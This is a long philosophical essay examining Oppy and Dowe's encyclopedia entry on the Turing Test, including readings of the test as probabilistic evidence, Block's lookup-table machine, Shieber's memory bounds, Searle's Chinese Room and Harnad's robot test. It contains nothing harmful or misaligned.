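# Graham Oppy and David Dowe on Block, Searle and French: three objections to the Turing Test

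## Oppy and Dowe's reading of the Turing Test as evidence of thought

In the Turing Test, an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, in a paper called "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, and offered a question about a game instead. Philosophers have argued since then about whether doing well at the game would show that a machine is certainly intelligent, show that it is probably intelligent, or show little about its intelligence.

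Graham Oppy, a philosopher, and David Dowe, a computer scientist, both of Monash University in Australia, survey that argument in *The Turing Test*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They first published the entry on April 9, 2003, and have revised it at least six times. The latest revision listed in the encyclopedia's *New in this Archive* is from October 4, 2021, and its *What's New* page for August to November 2026 lists no later one. GPT-3 is the newest language model in the entry. Much of the entry is about Turing's paper, including the nine objections that Turing raised against himself. The rest covers later philosophers' responses to the test, the tests they proposed in its place and, briefly, John Searle's Chinese Room argument.

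### The game and the prediction

Turing's game has three players: a person, a machine and an interrogator in a separate room. The interrogator knows the other two only as X and Y and can ask either one questions, such as whether X plays chess. The interrogator must then say which one is the person. The machine tries to cause a wrong answer, while the person tries to help the interrogator get it right.

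Turing introduced his test with a game between a man and a woman. Diane Proudfoot recounts in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that the man tries to make the interrogator decide wrongly, while Turing thought the woman's best strategy was to answer truthfully. Some scholars have concluded that Turing's machine has to pass for a woman. Oppy and Dowe agree with those who think the rest of Turing's paper, and his other writings of the time, point to a contest simply between a machine and a human being.

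Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Oppy and Dowe treat the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as settings that anyone running the test may adjust, and say Turing fixed them only for this forecast. The test could therefore be a good one even if the forecast failed, and they think the programs of the year 2000 would have disappointed him. Turing was more cautious elsewhere, and gave "at least 100 years" for an unrestricted version.

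The same distinction makes Oppy and Dowe wary of announcements that a program has passed the test. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a competition, which appears to meet the figure in Turing's forecast. But a program called PC Therapist had fooled half its judges in 1991. Both trials were very small, and neither gave strong evidence of how an average interrogator would do.

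### Two claims and four readings

Oppy and Dowe distinguish two claims that discussions of the test often conflate. The Turing Test Claim, as they call it, is that if something can pass for a person under demanding enough conditions, we have very good reason to think it intelligent. The Thinking Machine Claim is that a suitably programmed computer could in fact pass. One can hold either without the other. René Descartes, whom they quote at length in the 2003 version of *The Turing Test*, thought it inconceivable that a machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. He would have denied the Thinking Machine Claim, but Oppy and Dowe suspect that he would have accepted the Turing Test Claim. Someone else might expect computers to pass soon but deny that we would learn anything about their minds from it.

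Only the Turing Test Claim is about how strongly passing the test supports the conclusion that something thinks. The phrase "very good reason" allows several views of this, and Oppy and Dowe distinguish four.

The most ambitious claim about the Turing Test is that passing it is logically necessary and sufficient for intelligence, so that in any conceivable world all intelligent things pass and nothing else does. Oppy and Dowe doubt that many people have held this, but many objections, such as the complaint that the test is chauvinistic, make sense only if somebody does. Some intelligent creatures might have conversational conventions so unlike ours that any interrogator would pick them out at once. An intelligent machine might have moral scruples about pretending and answer truthfully when asked "Are you a machine?" Such beings would fail the test, which shows that something can be intelligent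 without passing. But they are no evidence against the claim that whatever passes is intelligent, because they don't pass.

The other three readings need only that converse, in a stronger or weaker form, and Turing claimed nothing more. The complaint is popular nonetheless. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a survey of the field, describes it as more common than the complaint that an unintelligent machine might pass. It would also count against Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, who wrote in 2020 that the test is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. Oppy and Dowe respond that Floridi and Chiriatti must have some quite different test in mind.

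Many philosophers have taken passing the test to be logically sufficient for intelligence, but not necessary. On this view, an unintelligent thing that passes is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor. The view fits well with behaviourism, which holds that to be intelligent is to behave, or be able to behave, in certain ways. Its defenders often set a high standard for passing, which can be as high as behaviour that nobody could tell from a human being's over a whole lifetime. One conceivable counterexample is enough to refute the view, and the standard candidate is Ned Block's machine that looks up every answer.

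A weaker proposal is that passing the test is a criterion for intelligence, which for Oppy and Dowe means a sufficient condition that further facts can defeat. They take the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that an "inner process" needs outward criteria. On this proposal, a pass entails intelligence only together with other truths about the world. Those truths should not mention minds, or the proposal becomes trivial, because any set of premises that includes "it has a mind" entails that the thing has a mind.

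Their example is hand simulation, in which a person carries out a program's steps by following written instructions. If somebody could produce a whole conversation this way without understanding it, the conversation would not show understanding. But if hand simulation at conversational speed is conceivable without being nomically possible, meaning that the actual laws of nature do not allow it, then it does not threaten the test in the actual world. Oppy and Dowe find this argument natural, but they point out that ruling out hand simulation does not rule out every other way of faking a conversation.

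On the last reading, a pass gives probabilistic support to the claim that the machine is intelligent, and the strength of that support depends on the test. Doing far better than chance in many long sessions against skilled opponents is strong evidence of intelligence, while getting through a single short session with novices is weak evidence. Oppy and Dowe think this is what Turing meant, and remark that it may not differ importantly from the criterion reading.

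### Probabilistic support

Oppy and Dowe's case for ascribing this view to Turing starts from his forecast. He predicted a rate of correct identifications, so they take the test to be a matter of rates, and argue that a given rate of success ought to raise our confidence that a machine thinks by some definite amount. They seem right about the rates. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) also argues from the forecast's 70 per cent figure that the test is statistical, and that it measures whether interrogators can distinguish machine from human. The step from rates to evidence is less secure, because someone who believed that fooling interrogators simply *is* being intelligent could have made the same forecast. Proudfoot (2020) ascribes to Turing a "response-dependence" view, on which whether a thing is intelligent depends partly on how observers react to it. Oppy and Dowe mention the dispute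 in their closing notes but do not pursue it.

Another passage in Turing's paper better supports Oppy and Dowe's probabilistic reading. Turing considers the objection that one could be certain a machine thinks only by being the machine. He replies that he would be content if people agreed that we might have as much reason to suppose that machines think as we have to suppose that other people do. This reply is about reasons for belief, as the probabilistic reading requires.

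Oppy and Dowe call the test greatly underspecified because Turing never said how much confidence a given success should produce. They say this depends partly on the amount of questioning, which matters more than its duration because five minutes can hold few exchanges or many. It also depends on the skill of the interrogator, which governs how deep and difficult the questions are, and on the skill of the human rival, whose job is to help the interrogator tell human from machine. The number of independent sessions matters too, especially if the people change from one to the next.

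Oppy and Dowe give the same answer to those who think the test is too easy. ELIZA, a simple conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, could seem intelligent to ordinary users for quite long stretches, but those users were not looking for a machine. An interrogator in the test knows that one of the two players is a machine and tries to identify which, and the machine has to avoid detection many times. The interrogators could also report probabilities instead of verdicts (75 per cent that A is the machine, say), which would yield more detailed data from the same sessions.

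The philosopher James Moor, who wrote about the test in 1976 and 2001, had already called it "inductive", meaning that new evidence can outweigh the evidence from a pass. For example, we would have to reconsider if we learned that a human had been running the machine by remote control. Oppy and Dowe agree that the evidence is defeasible, but they take this and similar passages to suggest that Moor pictured the test as a single event that the machine passes or fails.

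Selmer Bringsjord objected in a 1994 publication that an unintelligent machine might pass a single test by luck, even in a fairly long session with fairly expert players. Oppy and Dowe accept this point about a one-off test but deny that it applies to a repeated one, since enough long sessions with enough different experts make the chance of a lucky success as small as one likes. The arithmetic supports them. If interrogators catch a machine four times in five, it will fool at least three out of ten about a third of the time, but at least thirty out of a hundred only about one time in a hundred.

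Keith Gunderson raised a different objection in 1964. He compared Turing to a vacuum cleaner salesman who calls his product "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. Thinking, he argued, involves many abilities, and success in the game displays only one. Oppy and Dowe answer that conversation takes more than one ability. Over repeated sessions, interrogators will ask for sums, the rules of games and opinions on national politics, and they will soon detect a player without memory or general competence. Oppy and Dowe even call it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the game and bad at every other task.

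This is convincing for tasks that an interrogator can put into words, because the game already contains them. For other tasks "inconceivable" looks too strong, and since Oppy and Dowe favour a probabilistic reading, "improbable" would have been enough. Gunderson also complained that a machine might succeed for some reason other than intelligence. The breadth of conversation makes it harder for an unintelligent machine to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

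### What repetition can and cannot do

An illustration with invented numbers makes the difference between luck and a good fake easier to see. Suppose that before any testing the odds that a certain machine is intelligent are 1 to 99. Suppose also that an intelligent machine is five times likelier than an unintelligent one to pass any given session, say because it passes half its sessions and the unintelligent one passes a tenth. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds by five. One pass takes them to 5 to 99, still under 5 per cent. Three passes make intelligence slightly more likely than not. After ten independent passes the odds are

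$$\frac{1}{99} \times 5^{10} = \frac{9{,}765{,}625}{99} \approx 98{,}600 \text{ to } 1.$$

Failures count too. With these rates a failure multiplies the odds by 5/9, so five passes and five failures would leave them at only about 1.7 to 1. (This is the one place where the charge of chauvinism has something to say to the probabilistic reading. If many intelligent things would fail for irrelevant reasons, a failure should lower the odds by less.)

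So far, the only alternative to intelligence has been luck, and repeated passes quickly make luck an unlikely explanation. But the machine could also be a mimic, meaning an unintelligent machine that passes exactly as often as an intelligent one. Each pass multiplies the odds of both "intelligent" and "mimic" against "lucky" by five, so the odds between "intelligent" and "mimic" don't change, however many sessions there are. The table gives the odds, to 1, that the machine is intelligent, and all three columns start from 1 to 99.

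| Passes in a row | Luck is the only rival | A mimic is as likely beforehand as an intelligent machine | A mimic is 1,000 times less likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.97 | 31 |
| 10 | 98,600 | just under 1 | 990 |

The odds never rise above even in the middle case or above 1,000 to 1 in the last. They cannot exceed the odds one initially gave an intelligent machine over a mimic, however long the conversation.

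Moor's remote-controlled machine is a mimic in this sense. It would pass a thousand sessions as easily as one, because a person is doing the talking, and only an inspection of how it works would expose it. So his example doesn't need the assumption that the test happens once, and Oppy and Dowe are probably too quick to read that assumption into it. Their reply to Bringsjord stands, but it only addresses passing by luck. To get from many passes to high confidence, they also need mimics to be rare or impossible in the actual world, which the criterion reading left open.

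According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Dowe has elsewhere argued for a remedy, which is to also require that the machine hold a compressed representation of the subject under discussion. A store of ready-made answers would not qualify. To check this requirement, an examiner would have to look at how the machine works as well as what it says.

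## Ned Block's machine that looks up every answer

The best-known argument that an unintelligent thing could pass the Turing Test is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block describes a machine that could hold any typed conversation of up to an hour and yet, he thinks, plainly has no intelligence. By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else. Before describing the machine, he tries to give behaviourists the best possible definition of intelligence, so that the machine would be a counterexample to the strongest form of their view.

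### From passing to a capacity

The crudest behaviourist definition says that to be intelligent is to pass the Turing Test if somebody administers it. Under this definition the test cannot be wrong, so it would be absurd to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason. Behaviourists can avoid this problem by defining intelligence as a disposition to pass, because a machine could then pass by accident without having the disposition, or have it and still fail on a particular occasion.

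That still ties intelligence to human judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to his program ELIZA in private. Block therefore removes the judge and defines intelligence as the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He grants that behaviourists can say what makes a reply "sensible" without circularity. To meet this definition, a system must be able to reply sensibly to everything the interrogator might have said, so whether it counts as intelligent doesn't depend on the interrogator's skill at thinking up questions.

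Philosophers already had three standard objections to behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that what people do about a desire depends on their other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one on offer only if they recognise it as ice cream and don't mind owing a favour. Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and perfect pretenders who only act as if they were in pain. The third objection was that a paralysed person can be in pain without being disposed to do anything.

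Block accepts that these objections refute behaviourism about pain and desire. Applied to intelligence, they show only that an intelligent thing may not be disposed to act intelligently, perhaps because it believes that looking clever is against its interests. They don't give an example of an unintelligent thing that always acts intelligently. An actor can imitate pain perfectly without feeling any, but it is hard to see how anyone could imitate intelligence perfectly and without limit unless they had some.

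So the claim that the right disposition is sufficient for intelligence still stands. To make the condition necessary as well, Block replaces "disposition" with "capacity", since paralysed people and people playing dumb still have the capacity to reply sensibly. He calls the result the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence, and none of the older objections works against it.

### The machine

English has finitely many words, and a typist can type only a limited number in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might use the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks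 one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. In a neater version, the programmers store a branching tree with a single reply to each possible remark at each point.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent by the neo-Turing Test conception. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block concludes that no capacity for sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence. He also concludes that psychologism is true, meaning that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

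Block argues that he is not giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He imagines a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn this, we stop treating the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence, without changing what we mean by the word. The ordinary concept already allows for performances that only reflect somebody else's intelligence.

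Another worry is that psychologism is chauvinistic about unfamiliar minds. Block agrees that if we had traded with Martians and enjoyed their films for years, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their psychology differs from ours. But psychologism allows intelligent things to process information in different ways. The claim is only that at least one way, such as searching a list, does not amount to intelligence however good the results. Block admits that he can't say much about what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing. He doesn't think he needs to, since one can refute a definition of life by showing that it makes paper clips alive, without having a better definition.

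### The size of the table

The most obvious objection is that the machine would be too large, and Block estimates how large. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the machine would need about $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block's main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the neo-Turing Test conception is a claim about what intelligence is. He also thinks it would not help to treat the conception as a law of psychology, because the laws that rule out the table are physical, and people with our psychology could live in a world whose physics allowed it.

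This seems right against anyone who thinks passing the test is logically sufficient for intelligence. Block is less convincing when he adds that some version of the machine might be physically possible. He says matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the table could fit inside a head. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or use the tree, which stores shared openings only once. Or they could use a few trees and some tricks like ELIZA's to match ordinary people, who get bored and misread things.

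Even with a tree in which only the interrogator's fifty sentences branch, Block's own figures still give $10^{750}$ complete conversations. The tricks raise a different problem. Drew McDermott (2013) writes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that "one man's tricks are another man's trade." The pure table is a good example because everyone can see how little it does. If programmers shrank it enormously with clever techniques, we would have to know what those techniques were before we could call the result unintelligent.

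### Two ways out for a defender of logical sufficiency

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Oppy and Dowe discuss a creature called Blockhead. Unlike the typing machine, Blockhead looks just like a human being, and its table holds a response to every input it could distinguish at every stage of its life. Block also extends his argument to robots, reasoning that an intelligent being's senses might register only finitely many different stimuli. But Oppy and Dowe apply his remark about the toaster to Blockhead, when he made it about the typing machine.

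The difference between the typing machine and Blockhead matters because someone could reasonably doubt that Blockhead is conceivable and still have to answer the argument about the typing machine. The typing machine's programmers can model a person who, like Robinson Crusoe, has heard no news for twenty-five years. Blockhead's programmers have to anticipate everything that might happen around it for decades. McDermott suspects that anticipating even an hour could mean listing the possible positions of every atom within a light-hour.

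Oppy and Dowe think there are perhaps only two replies open to someone who holds that passing the Turing Test is logically sufficient for intelligence. One is to deny that Blockhead is logically possible. Since Blockhead certainly seems conceivable, this means denying that whatever we can properly conceive is possible, a controversy they leave open. The other is to say that Blockhead is intelligent. They suggest that its behaviour and the fact that it processes information, though not very efficiently, might together justify crediting it with some level of intelligence.

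The suggestion is thin as it stands. A thermostat processes information too, and Block disputes that the right behaviour makes up the difference. McDermott has a much better argument for the same reply. He starts with a program that really does model Aunt Bertha's mind. It reads a remark, works out a reply from its beliefs, updates the beliefs and then reads the next remark. It can repeat this cycle only a limited number of times in an hour. An automatic procedure could therefore replace the cycle with a separate branch for each possible first remark, and fill in the reply and the new beliefs in advance. It could then do the same for each possible second remark, and so on. In the end only a list of remarks and replies is left, which is Block's table. Compilers routinely make small changes of this sort to speed programs up. McDermott asks at what point the program stopped being intelligent,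 and finds no plausible answer.

But filling in the table's replies amounts to running the model of Aunt Bertha through every possible conversation. If the model thinks, it does so then, and the table only stores the results. McDermott himself disqualifies a table written by actors, because the interrogator would be talking to the actors after a delay. It is hard to see why a table written by a thinking program should count for more. So the second reply is possible but has a serious weakness, and Oppy and Dowe sensibly don't rest their case on it.

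### From logical to physical possibility

Oppy and Dowe's more promising argument, which underlies the criterion reading, is that Blockhead may be conceivable but is not possible under the laws of nature. They support this by quoting a calculation from the physicist Frank Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* about a person who simulates a mind by hand from a library of books.

Tipler estimates that a human brain can hold $10^{15}$ bits, and an average book about $10^6$, so that the program would fill more than 100 million books. People can recall any memory within about 100 seconds, so the person has 100 seconds to take down every book, look through it and put it back. If each book weighs half a kilogram and moves a metre, each move has to take about a millionth of a second, at about a thousand kilometres a second. Moving them all takes $3 \times 10^{19}$ joules, which calls for the output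 of 300 million large nuclear power stations. (Tipler is generous to the librarian. His own inputs give a billion books, and since more books would also have to move faster, the energy would be about a thousand times greater.)

Oppy and Dowe conclude that the laws of physics rule out the "combinatorial explosion" that a table for a human being requires. That is true, but it doesn't follow from Tipler's figures, which contain no such explosion. A store of $10^{15}$ bits is 125 terabytes, which an ordinary data centre can hold and search. Tipler has shown that a person could not shuffle the books in time, but this doesn't rule out a machine doing the same work. His library is also far too small to be Block's table.

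The table grows so quickly because it must store a reply for every possible history of the conversation. Suppose the interrogator had only ten possible remarks at each turn. The table would need 10 replies for the first exchange, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third. For fifty exchanges, it would need more than $10^{50}$ replies in total.

Real interrogators have far more than ten remarks to choose from. Oppy and Dowe cite a later count by McDermott, in which a table for fifty exchanges has about $10^{22278}$ nodes, or roughly $10^{446}$ possible remarks per turn. In the 2013 version, McDermott limited the interrogator to 500 characters, mostly made up of the 10,000 most common words, and still found about $10^{367}$ possible remarks. The observable universe has room for only about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubes one Planck length across, which is far smaller than any particle. So the replies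 for a single turn would not fit, even with one reply in each cube.

Oppy and Dowe mention this count in a closing parenthesis, as something that might tempt one to rule out hand simulation. It deserves more prominence, because it rules out the table itself, whether a person or a machine searches it.

Oppy and Dowe admit that even without the table, other ways of faking a conversation may be physically possible. Near the end of his paper, Block suggests some that don't need a table that grows exponentially. A computer might predict your typing by calculating the path of every particle in your body or the state of every neuron, or by applying a complete theory of your psychology.

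But Block calls these devices only "arguably" unintelligent, and he only sketches a reason. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, reports that Block has since said the claim goes too far. The simulations might exist, but it isn't clear that they would be unintelligent, so the clear case of an unintelligent mimic is still the table, which cannot exist.

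### Ben-Yami and Shieber

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects an earlier step in Block's argument. He argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than in the processing behind it. If he is right, the example gives no reason to accept psychologism, and Oppy and Dowe didn't need to concede that in some conceivable worlds behaviour doesn't settle whether something is intelligent.

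It is hard to find a fault in the machine that an interrogator could detect. Its ignorance of the news would not expose it, because the interrogator can tell it the news, and the table by construction contains a sensible response to being told. The machine's words may well lack the connection to things and events that ours have, since it never saw or did any of what it talks about. That would be a fault in a broad sense of "linguistic behaviour", but it would not appear in the hour of typed text that the interrogator sees.

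Shieber's answer is closer to Oppy and Dowe's. He grants that Block's machine is conceivable, and that intelligence therefore requires more than sensible replies. He proposes that the system must also manage without a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had considered a similar amendment and called it a surrender to psychologism, because it places a condition on what happens inside the system. Shieber accepts this, and argues that a purely behavioural test can still reveal whether a system meets the condition.

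His argument has two parts. The first is about getting from a sample of good replies to a general capacity. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a questioner puts randomly chosen challenges to somebody who claims to know or be able to do something, and the risk of error shrinks very fast as the challenges mount up. Say that a system has the capacity if it would reply well to at least half of all possible inputs, and suppose that it replies well to more than three quarters of $k$ inputs picked at random. The probability that a system without the capacity would do this is less than

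$$e^{-k/16},$$

which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred inputs and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for a thousand. Human interrogators don't pick their questions at random from everything one could say, so the exact figures don't carry over to a real test. They do support Oppy and Dowe's claim that repetition can make luck as unlikely as one wishes.

The second part is about storage. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out the longest test that a machine could pass from memory. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute at five bits a word, or about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second of conversation then multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. He generously allows the machine one bit of memory in every cube of space a Planck length across. His results for different stores are as follows.

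| Store | Longest test it could pass from memory |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring the time signals take | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, but small enough for signals to cross in time | about 27 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Making the universe ten times older adds only about 0.6 seconds to the first figure. In the 2015 blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber says a memorising machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds", which fits the last row best.

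This is the calculation that Oppy and Dowe needed in place of Tipler's. It puts a limit on every memorising machine, however fast its search, and so makes five minutes of good conversation strong evidence of something other than pure look-up. It also shows that the test can keep its value as evidence even if Block is right that intelligence depends on inner workings, because we can still learn something about them from behaviour. But it rules out only one kind of mimic, and Shieber himself says that he has answered Block's argument but has not shown that the test is sufficient for intelligence.

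### Language models and the table

A language model such as GPT-3 produces text by repeatedly calculating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The calculation uses a large set of numbers fixed by training on human writing. Oppy and Dowe quote the philosopher David Chalmers's speculation that GPT-3 "suggests a potential mindless path to artificial general intelligence". If Chalmers is right, such systems could be the physically possible imitations that Oppy and Dowe's argument does not rule out.

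Block's story about Jones is the best reason to compare these models with his machine. A model learns from sentences that intelligent people wrote and can reproduce some of them word for word, so its performance may partly reflect their intelligence. Block's hybrid of a few trees and a bag of tricks is a closer comparison here than the pure table.

A language model, however, is far too small to be a table. One with a trillion numbers of 16 bits each takes up $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. By Shieber's formula, a store of that size could hold ready-made replies for less than three seconds of talk. A model that keeps up a conversation for five minutes must therefore construct most of its replies instead of looking them up. Block allowed that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, even though people had designed it. Because its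 storage is limited, a language model has to generalise from what it learned. It is harder to say whether it does so with the "richness" that Block required, because he never explained how much is enough.

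## John Searle's Chinese Room

Block allowed that a machine with rich enough processing could be intelligent. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no program could be enough by itself.

Searle was arguing against a view he called "strong AI", which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He did not object to "weak AI", which only uses computers as a tool for studying the mind. His main example was a set of programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Whether he ate it isn't stated, but a reader can work out that he didn't, and so could a program with stored information about restaurants.

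Searle imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which is just squiggles to him. He then gets a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes. A third batch comes with rules for handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the rules "a program" and the symbols he hands back "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those.

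In the Chinese case, Searle has everything that a program could give a computer, yet he understands none of the Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding or thought. He still accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He even grants that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that one can describe a brain as running some program.

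### Oppy and Dowe's reconstruction

Oppy and Dowe take up the room briefly at the end of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and offer just one way of understanding the argument. It has four steps:

1. In some possible world, perhaps a very remote one, a person simulates a Chinese speaker by hand with no intelligence behind the answers.
2. This hand simulation is, in all relevant respects, a digital computation.
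3. No computer in the actual world differs from it in a way that could make the computer more intelligent.
4. So digital computers can't be intelligent.

Step 3 goes further than Searle did. A computer and a man with a rulebook are physically very different, and Searle treats the question of which materials could have the brain's power to produce a mind as empirical. Also, Oppy and Dowe write about intelligence, while Searle writes about understanding and "intentionality", the feature of mental states that makes them *about* something. Anyone who thinks a thing could be intelligent without understanding could accept Searle's whole argument and keep the Turing Test Claim.

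Oppy and Dowe's main verdict is that even if no computer can think, the test may still be a good one. In that case, it would give a wrong result about a computer only if the computer could pass, and none could if the laws of nature don't allow a computer to imitate intelligence. Without some reason to think such imitation is possible, they conclude, Searle's argument counts at most against Turing's confidence that computers would pass one day. That makes it an objection to the Thinking Machine Claim, not to the Turing Test Claim.

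Oppy and Dowe's logic is right, but the Chinese Room gives no reason to expect computers to fail the test, since Searle stipulates that the program works perfectly. Someone who accepts his conclusion must either predict that no computer will pass or stop trusting the test. Oppy and Dowe point out that one can take the first position, which is enough to show that Searle hasn't refuted the test, but they don't argue for preferring it to the second.

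### Passing without understanding

Searle took the second position. He says the man in the room passes the Turing Test in Chinese, and that this shows one system could pass with understanding and another without. He calls the test "unashamedly behavioristic". David Cole's separate Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Chinese Room Argument*, quotes a 1999 summary in which Searle again says the man passes without understanding a word of Chinese.

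Used this way, the room is, like Block's machine, a conceivable counterexample to the claim that passing the Turing Test is logically sufficient for intelligence. Oppy and Dowe notice the resemblance, but they should mention in their verdict that the room, if Searle describes it correctly, refutes this version of the claim. One can dismiss the room as physically impossible only when defending weaker versions.

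The Chinese Room is harder to set aside than Block's table, because a program that converses might be small. No person could run such a program at conversational speed. A language model with a trillion stored numbers, if it uses all of them, needs about two trillion multiplications and additions for each piece of a word. A person doing one per second would take more than 60,000 years to produce each piece. But a computer can do the same steps quickly, and Searle claims that the computer has nothing the person lacks. Oppy and Dowe move too easily from the idea that simulation by hand may be physically impossible to the idea that simulation by computer may be impossible too.

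Searle's example has a weakness that Block's doesn't. Hardly anyone thinks Block's lookup table is intelligent, but many people think a compact program with the same abilities would be.

One of Searle's replies to his critics brings him closer to Oppy and Dowe than his remarks about behaviourism suggest. He agrees that if a robot with a computer for a brain behaved just like a person, it would be rational, and indeed "irresistible", to credit it with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. So Searle, too, treats behaviour as evidence that further facts can defeat, but he disagrees with Turing by counting the fact that the robot runs a program as one of them.

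### Computers that pass

When Oppy and Dowe last revised their entry, they could reasonably say nobody had shown that computers could imitate intelligence well enough to pass the Turing Test. Language models have since passed some short versions of it. Anyone who accepts Searle's conclusion must hold that these models passed without being intelligent, and can no longer treat those versions as good tests of intelligence.

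That isn't yet a large concession, because the Turing Test Claim is only about tests under demanding conditions. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, argues that fooling judges in one session means nothing, and that a successful machine must be able to correspond like a person for a lifetime if need be. So a follower of Searle can still trust long tests with expert interrogators and predict that computers will fail them. But that prediction needs support from something other than the Chinese Room argument, and it becomes riskier each time a computer passes a harder version of the test.

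A follower of Searle could also keep the test for things that aren't computers. Oppy and Dowe stress that the same format would work for animals or aliens. But on Searle's view, a pass would show only that the hidden player was either intelligent or a computer, and somebody would have to inspect the player to find out which.

### The systems reply

All this assumes that nothing in the room understands Chinese. According to the systems reply, the man is part of a system that also contains the rules, the stored symbols and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Cole reports that Block was one of the first to make this reply.

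Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He infers that the system wouldn't either, because it is just a part of him. That inference is weak, since a part can have properties that the whole lacks, such as a hand's property of fitting into a glove.

Searle considers whether the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that they are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that crediting the Chinese subsystem with understanding because it passes the Turing Test begs the question, since the test's adequacy is part of the dispute. He also thinks it would be hard to know where to stop attributing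 understanding, since one can describe even a stomach as processing information.

The charge of begging the question is fair, but it applies to Searle as well. When he says what the Chinese subsystem knows, he describes what the man knows about the symbols, but supporters of the reply say the man and the subsystem know different things. They also have at least some reason to treat the subsystem differently from a stomach, which can't answer questions about a story. Harnad, who is on Searle's side here, admits that following the rules might logically create a second mind in the man's head, but he finds it very hard to believe that memorising meaningless rules could do this. This appeal to implausibility seems to be about the strongest form of Searle's argument.

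### Harnad's robot test

Oppy and Dowe sketch two replies, one of which adds details to the room until it no longer seems obvious that nothing in it is intelligent. For example, the hand simulation might control a robot with sensors, and its rules might change as it runs. Searle had already answered a similar reply by supposing that some of the Chinese symbols come from a television camera and that some of the symbols the man hands out move the robot's legs. The man wouldn't know this, and would still be matching shapes. Searle also notes that anyone who asks for sensors has conceded that handling symbols isn't enough.

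Harnad accepts that concession and builds on it. He calls the ordinary typed test T2, or the "pen-pal" version. T3, his robot version, which he had earlier called the Total Turing Test, also requires the candidate to deal with objects and people in a way that nobody could tell from a human being's. He thinks Searle has discredited T2, but only for candidates that do nothing except compute.

Harnad argues that we normally can't find out whether something else has a mind, because we would have to be it. Programs are an exception. If running a program is supposed to produce a mind no matter what runs it, Searle can run it himself and report that he understands nothing. He can't do the same with a camera or a mechanical arm, because these have to respond physically to light and objects, and a person following rules about their signals doesn't do that. So the room can't show that a robot that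 passes T3 lacks a mind, though Harnad doesn't claim that passing would prove it has one.

Oppy and Dowe doubt that Harnad's robot test adds anything. Harnad himself thinks a machine would quite likely need a robot's abilities to converse as well as we do. If so, any machine that passes the typed test could also pass the robot test, and there is little reason to replace one with the other. Oppy and Dowe seem to rely on a similar idea when they say that GPT-3 is not close to passing the Turing Test because it "neither perceives nor acts", although Turing's players only have to type.

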